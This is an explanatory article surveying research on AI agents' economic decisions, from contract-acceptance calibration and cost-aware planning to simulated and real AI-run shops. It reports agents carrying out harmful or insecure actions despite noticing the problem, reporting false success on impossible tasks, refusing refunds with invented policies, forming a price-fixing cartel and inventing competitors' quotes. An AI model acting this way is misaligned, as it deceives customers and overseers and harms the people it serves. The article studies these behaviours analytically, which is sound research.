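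By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of its offers, and its profits had risen, although it had become no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Its stated chance of success fell only a little, so most of the improvement came from greater caution. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more as they gained experience. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made roughly no profit, and Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. By the ninth contract, every model still put its average chance of success above 50%.

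The models' mistake here was misjudging their chance of success. The prompt included the penalty for failing, and declining a contract carried no penalty. The prompt also included a warning that accepting a contract and failing meant the model had been overconfident.

The selection of contracts doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. Nothing at the start indicated that half the contracts would be too hard for them, but they were also overconfident on the full set of 1,140 programming tasks from which the researchers drew the contracts. A bigger limitation is that the researchers switched off extended reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before estimating their chances. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, so the results may not hold for models from 2026.

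The experiment had no human participants either. The paper cites earlier tests on trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which models were about as good as people, or better, at predicting which of their answers would be correct. Overconfidence about one's own abilities is therefore a poor way to distinguish models from people.

### How hard was it to pass as rational?

To test whether the models' decisions were rational given their own estimates, the researchers grouped the contracts by the model's profit so far, from −$8 to $8. In each group, they looked for the cut-off that best separated the contracts the model accepted from those it declined. Almost all decisions fell on the correct side of that cut-off.

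A rational agent whose estimate equals the cut-off *p* is indifferent between accepting and declining. At a profit of *w* dollars, this means

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

The researchers set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 and worked out the other values one at a time. For example, if the cut-off at zero profit is 0.7, then 0.7 + 0.3 × *u*(−1) = 0, so *u*(−1) is about −2.33. Losing a dollar is then more than twice as bad as winning one is good. All the models were risk-averse by this measure.

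It means little that every utility function rose with profit, because rearranging the equation gives

*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*) = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)).

The fraction is positive for any cut-off between 0 and 1. The researchers had set *u*(1) above *u*(0), so every other step had to rise too, whatever the model chose.

A model could fail the test only by not sticking to a cut-off. For example, it would have failed if it had accepted contracts when its estimate was 60% and declined them when its estimate was 80%, with the same profit so far. The test isn't very demanding, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the decisions, and the model wrote down its estimate immediately before each decision. Even a model that accepted every contract would have passed, because a cut-off below its lowest estimate would fit all its decisions.

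A harder test would increase the penalty to $3. A risk-neutral agent should then raise its cut-off from 50% to 75%, and researchers could use the utility function they had already fitted to predict the shift for a risk-averse model. The existing test does show that the estimates are closely connected to the decisions.

### Confidence during a long task

In the same paper's last experiment, ten models tried to fix bugs in real software projects, using 499 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each call they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding.

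As a well-calibrated agent works, its confidence rises on some tasks and falls on others, but these changes cancel out, so its average estimate stays at its true success rate. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, even though the researchers let them reason this time.

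An invoice agent that sees "no match" has a clear sign of failure, but a coding agent may get few such signs, since it can read files, edit them and run commands whether or not it has understood the bug. Perhaps the models treated this activity as a sign of progress. The faulty input to their decisions was again their estimated chance of success, which became less accurate for the Sonnet models as the work went on.

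The experiment doesn't show that the models would have continued at a loss, because tool calls were free and the models had no reason to stop early.

### Finding the cheapest plan

An agent that judges its chances well can still waste money by choosing an expensive route. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents find the cheapest way to complete a travel-planning task. Each step has its own tool, priced between 15 and 25. Bundled tools perform several steps at once for roughly the sum of the separate prices. For example, if one step costs 20 and the next 18, a bundle of both at 37 saves 1. The agent sees all the prices in advance.

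A task with *n* steps can be divided into consecutive bundles in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. The benchmark excludes the bundle that does everything at once, which leaves 15 possible plans for five steps and 127 for eight. The table shows how often the agent followed the cheapest plan exactly. The simple rule picks the tool with the lowest average cost at each step.

| Model | Five steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|
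| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.5% | 1.6% |
| Simple rule | 10.8% | 3.4% |

Most models still completed the travel task about 90% of the time, so a test of task completion alone would not have shown the difference. Models that wrote out more of the possible plans before choosing tended to do better.

An exact match is a harsh standard, because it treats a plan that costs slightly too much like one that costs twice as much. On eight-step tasks, GPT-5 overspent by 0.311 on average, but by only 0.029 when Qian and colleagues left out runs with repeated or unnecessary tool calls, so at least 90% of its overspend came from runs with such calls. If these figures are in the same units as the prices, as the definition implies, picking a slightly worse plan cost GPT-5 almost nothing. By the standard of bounded rationality,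 comparing 127 plans to save so little may not be worth the computation.

The models did worse when prices changed halfway through a task. GPT-5's rate of exact matches fell by about 20 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the hardest version, GPT-5 found the cheapest plan only 34.9% of the time. Banning a tool changed the best plan more than changing prices did, but it reduced performance less. This is probably because the agent received a message about a ban but had to notice a price change for itself.

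The agents mishandled one input to their decisions, the cost of an attempt. In the fixed-price tasks they knew the costs but didn't always compare them well. They may have kept using old costs after prices changed.

### What happens when agents can see their budget

An agent can also stop too early. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that search the web to answer hard questions. On the BrowseComp benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro could make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages per question. It made 14 searches and opened 1.4 pages on average, and answered 12.6% of the questions correctly. It stopped after concluding that it had found the answer or was stuck, with no information about how many searches and pages it had left.

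The researchers then added a Budget Tracker, which prints the used and remaining budget after every tool result. With the same limits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 14.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 12.2% to 14.0%. The tracker also helped Gemini with a much smaller budget:

| Limit for each tool | Budget shown? | Correct answers | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
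| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Raising the limit from 10 to 100 without showing the budget produced 2.3 more correct answers per 100 questions and cost an extra $4.70, or about $2 for each additional correct answer. Keeping the limit at 10 but showing the budget produced 2.5 more correct answers for an extra $1.60, or 64 cents each. These gains are small compared with the variation between runs, but accuracy rose for all three models on all three search benchmarks.

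Part of the effect may come from the tracker's advice rather than its numbers. The tracker begins with guidance on how to use the tools at different budget levels, and every update includes an instruction to make the best use of the agent's resources. An experiment that showed agents only the remaining budget would show how much the advice contributes.

Leaving some of the budget unused isn't necessarily a mistake, because a budget limits how much an agent can use but doesn't set how much it should use. Whether Gemini stopped too early depends on how much a correct answer is worth. Without the tracker, though, Gemini lacked the information about its resources that it needed to decide when to stop.

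Liu and colleagues also built a more elaborate scaffold that checks each proposed answer against the question, then decides whether to accept it, keep investigating or switch to a different lead, taking the remaining budget into account. Gemini's accuracy rose to 18.7% when this scaffold stopped at the first answer that passed the check, and to 24.6% when it made new attempts until the budget ran out. The improvement therefore came partly from better decisions along the way and partly from using more of the budget.

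### Carrying on despite visible harm

Searching for too long wastes money, but an agent that controls a whole computer can also do damage. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, use the term "blind goal-directedness" for a tendency to pursue a user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They built a benchmark called BLIND-ACT, which has 90 tasks on a simulated desktop, 30 of each of these kinds:

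- **Harmful context.** The instruction looks harmless, but something in the files or on the screen makes it harmful. In one task, the agent has to copy the text of a file into a comment on somebody's post, and the file contains a death threat.
- **Ambiguity.** The instruction leaves out something important. A user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often guess from the file names, run the wrong one and delete everything.
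- **Contradictory or impossible goals.** The user wants to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them, or asks for a 20,000 GB partition on a disk that is far too small.

The agent had up to 15 steps and could end a task by reporting failure, so it had a way to stop.

The researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini to judge whether the agent in each run had intended to do the undesirable thing and whether it had finished doing it. The model was given the agent's reasoning and actions, along with a note explaining what was wrong with the task. To check its judgments, three of the researchers labelled 48 of GPT-4.1's runs themselves, and their labels matched o4-mini's 93.75% of the time. All of o4-mini's mistakes about intentions were in the contradictory or impossible tasks, where it labelled 10 of 16 runs as blindly goal-directed and the researchers labelled 7. The rates for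 those tasks may therefore be too high.

The last column of the table shows the results with the agent prompted to pause before every step and consider safety, feasibility and context.

| Model | Intended | Completed | Intended, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% | 45.6% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% | 63.3% |
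| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 77.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% | 82.1% |
| Average of all nine models | 80.8% | 41.3% | 61.4% |

Shayegani and colleagues tried their tasks on several agents and kept only the tasks that reliably produced the behaviour, so the 80.8% average doesn't estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The differences between prompts are more informative because the tasks were the same. Llama usually intended to go ahead but lacked the skill to finish, so its low completion rate is not a sign of caution.

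The warning contained no information about the death threat or the size of the disk. If it made an agent stop, the agent must already have been able to recognise the problem but hadn't considered it. This consequence-blindness, rather than ignorance, seems to account for about two thirds of Claude Opus 4's failures, but a much smaller share of DeepSeek-R1's.

Other failures persisted even when the agent recognized the problem. With a shorter warning in its prompt, o4-mini wrote that giving everyone access to the files was insecure, suggested a safer setting, and then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the partition was unsafe and wouldn't fit on the disk, but tried to create it anyway because the user had asked for it.

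Agents get a different part of the decision wrong in each of the three kinds of task. An agent that posts a death threat has not taken the harm into account. One that runs the wrong script has overestimated the chance that its guess is right. Claude Sonnet 4 had the facts about the partition right but seems to have placed too much value on doing what the user had asked.

### Recognising an impossible task

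Any money spent attempting an impossible task is wasted. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested whether agents notice when they lack a tool they need. They had agents based on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 complete tasks from four existing benchmarks, then removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. This left 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible. Human reviewers checked 283 of them and confirmed that about 95% were impossible.

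Before starting, each model had to judge whether the task was feasible and reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. The table shows how often five of the nine models continued anyway, and how often they succeeded at the original tasks.

| Model | Continued on impossible tasks | Succeeded at original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 59.0% |
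| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 57.9% |

The models that were best at stopping were not the best at completing the tasks. The worst results came from a set of customer-service tasks with many dependent steps, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on 106 of 107 impossible tasks.

Agents used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens when they continued as when they stopped. GPT-5.5, for example, averaged 6,000 tokens when it continued and 1,300 when it stopped. The difference is small for one task but adds up over many.

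A model that "continued" may, however, have answered without trying the tools. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which, they say, a model had correctly completed an impossible task. In 91 of them, the model had answered directly, without using any of the required tools. They suspect that the models remembered the answers from their training data. But for every model and benchmark, their count of correctly completed tasks equals the number of tasks on which the model continued, so the counts probably include wrong answers too. Many of these models seem to have recalled or made up an answer rather than searched for a missing tool.

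*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes similar behaviour in agents given unachievable goals. Some made up buttons that weren't on the screen, skipped the impossible step or reported success too early. Such an agent stops before it has spent much, so a spending cap would not catch the failure, and its user believes that the work is done.

Splitting planning and execution between two models greatly reduced the problem. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of the impossible tasks when it worked alone, but on only 2.6% when it planned and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan. Changing the planner affected the rate much more than changing the model that carried out the plan. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to list the abilities a task requires before work starts, which exposes the missing tool. A planner that rejected every task would score 0%, so a low rate is useful only if the planner still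 approves tasks that are possible.

These agents had a stop signal and were told to use it, so their main error was in estimating the chance of success. But the experiment doesn't show whether they failed to notice the missing tool or noticed and carried on.

### Knowing that a task is blocked and stopping

In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether agents recognized an obstacle and whether they acted on it. They took tasks that agents do by typing commands and made each one impossible or unclear. One task asked the agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. To pass, an agent had to identify the obstacle, avoid faking a result, and formally abandon the task for the right reason.

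GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked tasks but met the full standard in only 26 of those. Some of the other 28 failures may have been minor, such as giving an incomplete reason, so they don't show how often GPT-5.5 continued despite the obstacle. But a wrong estimate of the chance of success can't fully explain them, because the agent knew about the obstacle and had an approved way to stop, which it didn't use properly. This fits the suspicion from the slot-machine experiment that models have difficulty ending a task.

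Chen and colleagues then tried to fix the problem without retraining the model. They had GPT-5.5 propose changes to the scaffold over eight rounds, and kept the version that handled the blocked tasks best. The share of blocked tasks that met the standard rose from 45.3% to 93.8%, but they had used these same tasks to choose the scaffold.

The researchers ran the same kind of search on customer-service tasks for an online shop and tested the chosen scaffold on new tasks. It met the standard in 8 of 32 blocked tasks, the same as before the changes, but solved only 9 of 32 feasible tasks, down from 19. When they also rewarded the scaffold for solving feasible tasks, it met the standard in 10 of 32 new blocked tasks and solved 19 of 32 feasible ones. The two extra successes on blocked tasks could easily be chance, since each task was run only once.

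In another test, the scaffold itself detected obstacles in 53 of the 64 command-line tasks and recorded that the agent had abandoned them. Chen and colleagues gave the agent no credit for these, which is right as a measure of its judgement. A company that wants to avoid wasted work may not mind whether the model or the scaffold stops a hopeless run, but it would care about the ten feasible customer-service tasks lost when the researchers rewarded only stopping.

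## Businesses run by agents, simulated and real

Running a business tests whether an agent can keep acting sensibly for months, even if none of its decisions is hard. A shop has no end point like the one a coding agent reaches when its tests pass. Today's orders determine what the shop can sell next week, and a mistake keeps costing money until somebody corrects it.

### A vending machine with $500

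In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. They founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how well agents run businesses. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. A run lasts 2,000 messages, but it ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

The agent can email suppliers, search the web for products, check its balance and stock, and let a day pass. It instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human helper, to fill the machine, collect the cash or change prices. The model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so it has a scratchpad and two other places to store notes. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the variety of products, the weather, the month and the day of the week.

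Setting a price slightly wrong may reduce profit only slightly. Suppose a can costs the agent $1 and ten customers a day buy it at $2. If a price of $2.40 drives away three of them, the agent earns 7 × $1.40 = $9.80 a day instead of $10. But an empty machine earns nothing and still costs $2 a day.

Each model had five runs, and one person did the task once, for five hours. Net worth in the table is cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price.

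| Player | Average net worth | Net worth in worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more on average than the person did in their single run, but it sold nothing in at least one of its runs. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played, which may be true but can't be established from one run.

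### How the runs collapsed

Most collapses began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived as soon as the expected delivery date in the supplier's email came. Sometimes they arrived later in the day, so when the agent told its helper to fill the machine in the morning, the helper reported an error. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours and checking the stock again.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also got one of the rules wrong, treating ten days without sales as the end of the business. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that the business was closing. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI, in a simulated email, as a financial cybercrime. It counted $24 as stolen and $476 as remaining. It answered every further prompt to continue by replying that the business was dead.

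That agent gave up far too early, with 95% of its money left. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also wrong about the state of its business, but it carried on for far too long. It checked its stock once, before an order had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then wrote to the supplier every day, at first threatening legal action in 30 days and eventually in one second. By day 77 it was demanding $30,926.50 over a $272.50 order that had long since arrived.

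Running out of memory doesn't seem to cause the agents to stop selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its history first exceeded the 30,000-token limit. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

Backlund and Petersson also varied the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. At $5, every run ended within 100 simulated days. With no fee, the agent sold no more than it had at $2 and tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. They suggest this was because it lacked the pressure of a recurring cost. The fee is the same whatever the agent does that day, so it gives an ideal profit-maximiser no reason to work harder except to avoid bankruptcy, and idling was a mistake at any fee. Five runs per setting are also too few to detect a small effect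 when results vary this much.

### The latest scores

These collapses are a poor guide to how the strongest models of 2026 perform. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version in which the agent has to operate for a full simulated year, some suppliers try to exploit it, deliveries fail, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 topped the leaderboard, turning $500 into an average of $11,181.87 over five runs.

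The two versions differ in length and scoring, so the rise from $2,218 doesn't measure progress exactly. An average can also hide a bad run. If one of Claude Opus 5's five runs had ended with the original $500, the overall average would have been the same as long as the other four averaged about $13,850.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, nearly six times as much as the best model made. The estimate is useful even if no person has achieved it, but it is less reliable than a measured human score. Even the best model makes far less money than an ideal agent would.

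*AutoVend* (2026) points out that final balances also show little about why an agent succeeds or fails. A low balance could come from an agent that sets bad prices all year or from one that does everything well until it forgets to restock. Newer simulations of a supermarket, a cross-border shop and a group of online stores add other measures. One scores different parts of the business separately, and another traces profits and losses to particular actions.

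### Ruthless with customers

Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a 2026 working paper by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School. Working with Andon Labs, they had 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, run a vending business for a simulated year. The agents again started with $500 and paid $2 a day. Their task was to maximise profit, and their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited breaking the law or treating people unfairly.

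The agents refused refunds by calling defects normal product variation, or by citing company policies that didn't exist. In some runs, four agents shared a market and could email each other. Three of them formed a price-fixing cartel, which they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member found another selling below the agreed price and called this a "declaration of war". Soltes says the misconduct was deliberate and served to maximise profit.

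This and an episode that Reece (2026) quotes from TechCrunch are both much closer to the cold optimiser than anything in the first Vending-Bench runs. In that episode, GPT-5.6 Sol was competing with other models that also bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. It persuaded them to agree on a minimum price of $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself.

A seller that breaks a pricing deal can make more money, at least for a day. Suppose three sellers share 90 customers who buy wherever the price is lowest. If all three charge $2.15, each makes 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. If one drops its price to $2.14, it gets all the customers and makes 90 × $0.64 = $57.60. But the others can respond the next morning, so whether cheating pays over a year depends on how long they would otherwise have kept to the deal.

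### Charging agents for thinking

Soltes and Jung also charged the agents for the tokens they used. Unlike the $2 fee, this charge depends on what the agent does, so thinking costs money. The agents weighed refund requests carefully at first, but later economised by dismissing most of them, often without review. Soltes compares this to the short-sighted and biased behaviour of people under similar constraints.

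Ignoring its mail might be an agent's most profitable policy, even if it looks irrational. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that agents in Vending-Bench 2 are charged $100 per million output tokens, so 1,000 tokens of deliberation cost 10 cents. Suppose an agent uses that many tokens to consider each refund request, and that one request in 20 comes from a customer whose goodwill is worth $1 more than the refund, while the other 19 aren't worth paying. Considering a request then gains the agent 5 cents on average, which is less than the 10 cents it costs, so the agent should refuse them all unread. If one request in five were worth paying, the average gain would be 20 cents, and the agent should read its mail.

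So the behaviour fits both the profit-maximiser and Simon's bounded decision-maker, because an agent can care only about profit and still pursue it with a crude shortcut. A shortcut is good rather than careless if the agent drops it when it stops being profitable. Soltes describes agents that came to treat thinking about refunds as a burden, which is a reason to think less but doesn't amount to working out how much less.

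An experiment could settle whether the agent deleted requests out of habit or because it had weighed the costs of reading them. It could make refused customers stop buying, or cut the price of tokens. An agent that had weighed the costs would go back to reading the requests, while one acting out of habit would keep deleting them even as its sales fell.

Withholding refunds also seems to have saved little money. In the competitive version of Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens, with no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won. TechFeed gives final balances in the July round of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $7,000 for Claude Opus 5. If the $655 covers the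 same six runs, GPT-5.6 Sol paid about $109 a run, and refusing every refund would have added only 1% or 2% to its balance.

A real shop that refused every refund would risk lawsuits, angry reviews and trouble with its bank. The simulation seems to have left out most of these risks. Agents could report misconduct to the management, but every report got the same automated reply and nothing happened. Claude Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices might break US competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. This doesn't show what the model would do where breaking the law has consequences.

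TechRepublic links the $11,182 record to broken truces with rival agents, but TechFeed attributes it to solo runs, which had no rivals, so collusion can't explain the record. Other misconduct may still have helped, since Andon Labs also caught the model inventing competitors' quotes to get better prices from suppliers.

Models differ in this respect even within one family. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their deceptive behaviour, but also made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 behaved more like the earlier models and produced justifications for its misconduct. Such justifications make it harder to infer motives from an agent's written reasoning, as Soltes does when he compares the logs to evidence of criminal intent. A model that writes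 "this is normal product variation" may be explaining its decision or making an excuse for it.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

In the simulations, formulas determine what customers buy, whereas real customers can influence the shopkeeper's decisions by talking to it. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It searched the web for products, set prices and chatted with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

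The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for harmful items, but it was a poor trader. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, then sold them at a loss. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get the same drink for free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out.

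Employees also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic staff, who made up about 99% of its customers. At that discount, an item that cost $80 and was listed at $100 sold for $75, a $5 loss instead of a $20 profit. When somebody questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius could state the problem and a solution, but its behaviour changed only briefly. Memory may have been part of the trouble, since the shop's full history didn't fit into Claudius's context and it had to rely on notes. Anthropic also thinks that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to give customers what they asked for.

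Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that went much better. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, ran the shop. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, keep records on its customers, and collect payment before it ordered anything. It also had instructions to research the price and delivery time of any new product a customer requested before replying. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

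Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and approved financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Cash refused more than 100 requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled that of store credits.

These figures don't show that the shop became less generous overall. A 10% discount on a $20 item costs the shop $2, while a full refund costs $20. Anthropic suspects the business became profitable despite Cash, its CEO. Cash and Claudius sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". They also ran on the same underlying model, so Cash had many of Claudius's blind spots. Like the pair of agents that talked each other into a failing investment, they offer little support for the idea that a second agent will catch the first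 one's mistakes.

Anthropic counts the compulsory research among the changes that helped most. It plausibly helped because an agent that has just looked up the cost of a cube has that number in its context when it quotes a price. Showing the purchase price of every item probably helped for the same reason. But these results do not show how much of the improvement came from any single change, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period and ran no comparison shop with the old ones. The employees had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

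### Does training for helpfulness explain the losses?

After the second phase, Anthropic still suspected that many of the problems came from training for helpfulness. The company says Claudius made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This explanation fits the discounts, the free tungsten and the manager that approved nearly everything. In the terms used for the invoice agent, the error is in the value the agent places on success. It gives too much weight to pleasing the person it is talking to and too little to the profit it is supposed to make.

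Helpfulness doesn't explain everything Claudius did. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. Buying it would have pleased the customer and made $85, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Helpfulness also can't explain why Claudius told customers for a time to send their payments to a nonexistent account, or why it claimed one morning that it would deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer.

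The simulations fit this explanation even less well. All the Claude models are trained to be helpful, yet Claude Opus 5 ignored customers who were owed refunds. The difference may arise because a customer in Slack can keep arguing, while a simulated customer whose email goes unread cannot. Each model in the competitive simulation also had instructions to make more money than its rivals, which may have pushed it harder towards profit than Claudius's instructions did. Researchers could test these possibilities by giving one model the same instructions throughout and varying only whether customers can reply.

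Anthropic's staff weren't typical customers either. They tried to buy gold bars below the market price, and one got Claudius and its manager ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. When Anthropic lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters there manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The agent had started with $1,000, and according to Futurism, its purchases included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

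Attempts to cheat an agent show what a determined customer can get away with, but not how much the agent would lose to ordinary customers, most of whom aren't trying to cheat it. A company that opens an agent to the public should still worry about the determined ones, because they will come once word spreads that the shop gives things away.

### Agents that bargain for people

Anthropic also ran a marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold things on behalf of 69 of its employees, and published its findings in 2026. Agents that used a stronger model got better deals, but the employees with the weaker model generally didn't notice they had done worse. The instructions people gave their agents made little difference to the results.

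*Agentic Interactions* found nearly the opposite in another experimental marketplace, where people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them. Results varied with the characteristics of the person who wrote the instructions, often more than with shared information or code. They also varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. The 69 volunteers in the other marketplace all came from one AI company and may have written similar instructions, and the sample was small enough to miss a moderate effect.

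In both experiments, an agent's success depends on something other than the deal itself. If a seller would accept $20, an ideal agent should get the highest price the buyer will pay, no matter who wrote its instructions. If two sellers with the same lamp and the same minimum price end up with $25 and $40, at least one agent got less than it could have, but its owner sees only that the lamp sold for more than $20.

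### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a real shop in San Francisco, with a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to turn a profit. The lease runs for three years at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, designed the logo and hired two employees. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna scheduled nobody for opening day and had to find someone at the last minute.

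After five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget remained. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the shop's revenue at about $20,000 and the cost of running the model at about the same. Rent would have been $37,500, bringing the total for rent and model use to about $57,500. The fall in the budget plus the revenue implies total spending of at most about $60,000, which would leave around $2,500 for stock, wages and furniture. Andon Labs is therefore probably paying some costs separately, which would make the shop's true loss larger than the fall in its budget.

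The loss is weak evidence about Luna's judgement, because a skilled human manager might also have lost money. Luna's sales didn't even cover the rent, and the founders told reporters from the start that they didn't expect the business to be lucrative.

Individual decisions are more informative, but they also need careful interpretation. Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. If the shop paid $15 for each copy, the higher price raises the profit per copy from $10 to $33, so it is the better choice unless it drives away more than about 70% of buyers. etailment attributes the low revenue partly to such prices, which is plausible because customers can order the book on their phones while standing in the shop.

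Luna's treatment of its staff is easier to judge. It wrote an attendance policy, but the policy was in its notes and not in its context, so it affected no decisions for months. Meanwhile, one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for existing policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner.

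Forgetting doesn't explain all of Luna's leniency. In July, another employee said the shop would open half an hour late, then opened it 91 minutes late. Luna logged "no issue". It was then running on Claude Fable 5, the model that Andon Labs had criticised a month earlier for misconduct in the vending simulation.

This makes it hard to call the model itself ruthless or kind. Luna deals with people who reply to its messages, and a separate system compares its behaviour with its instructions and alerts the staff when Luna breaks them. Andon Labs has stepped in several times because Luna overlooked employment law. Any of these conditions could affect Luna's behaviour, and so could the task, because the cost of forgiving lateness is less visible to an employer than the cost of a refund. Petersson has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more profit, but those models may not be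 as ruthless in a real shop.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared two weeks after the handover. Kenh14's later *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) was much less positive. It reported that Mona noticed the café was throwing away unsold pastries and stopped ordering fresh food altogether. This ended the waste, but lunchtime customers found an empty display and left.

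The story, if accurate, illustrates how an agent could minimise one cost and ignore a larger one. If a café throws away $30 of pastries a day but makes $100 on the ones it sells, dropping pastries to eliminate the waste would lose it $70 a day. But the report is weak evidence because it is secondhand, relies heavily on one barista, and gives June as the start of an experiment that PYMNTS had covered in May.

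### Closing the books

Mistakes in a company's accounts can go unnoticed for months. In 2025 the accounting company Penrose used its AccountingBench benchmark to test whether models could close the books of a real software business month after month. Closing the books means recording every transaction in the right category and checking that the totals match outside records such as bank statements.

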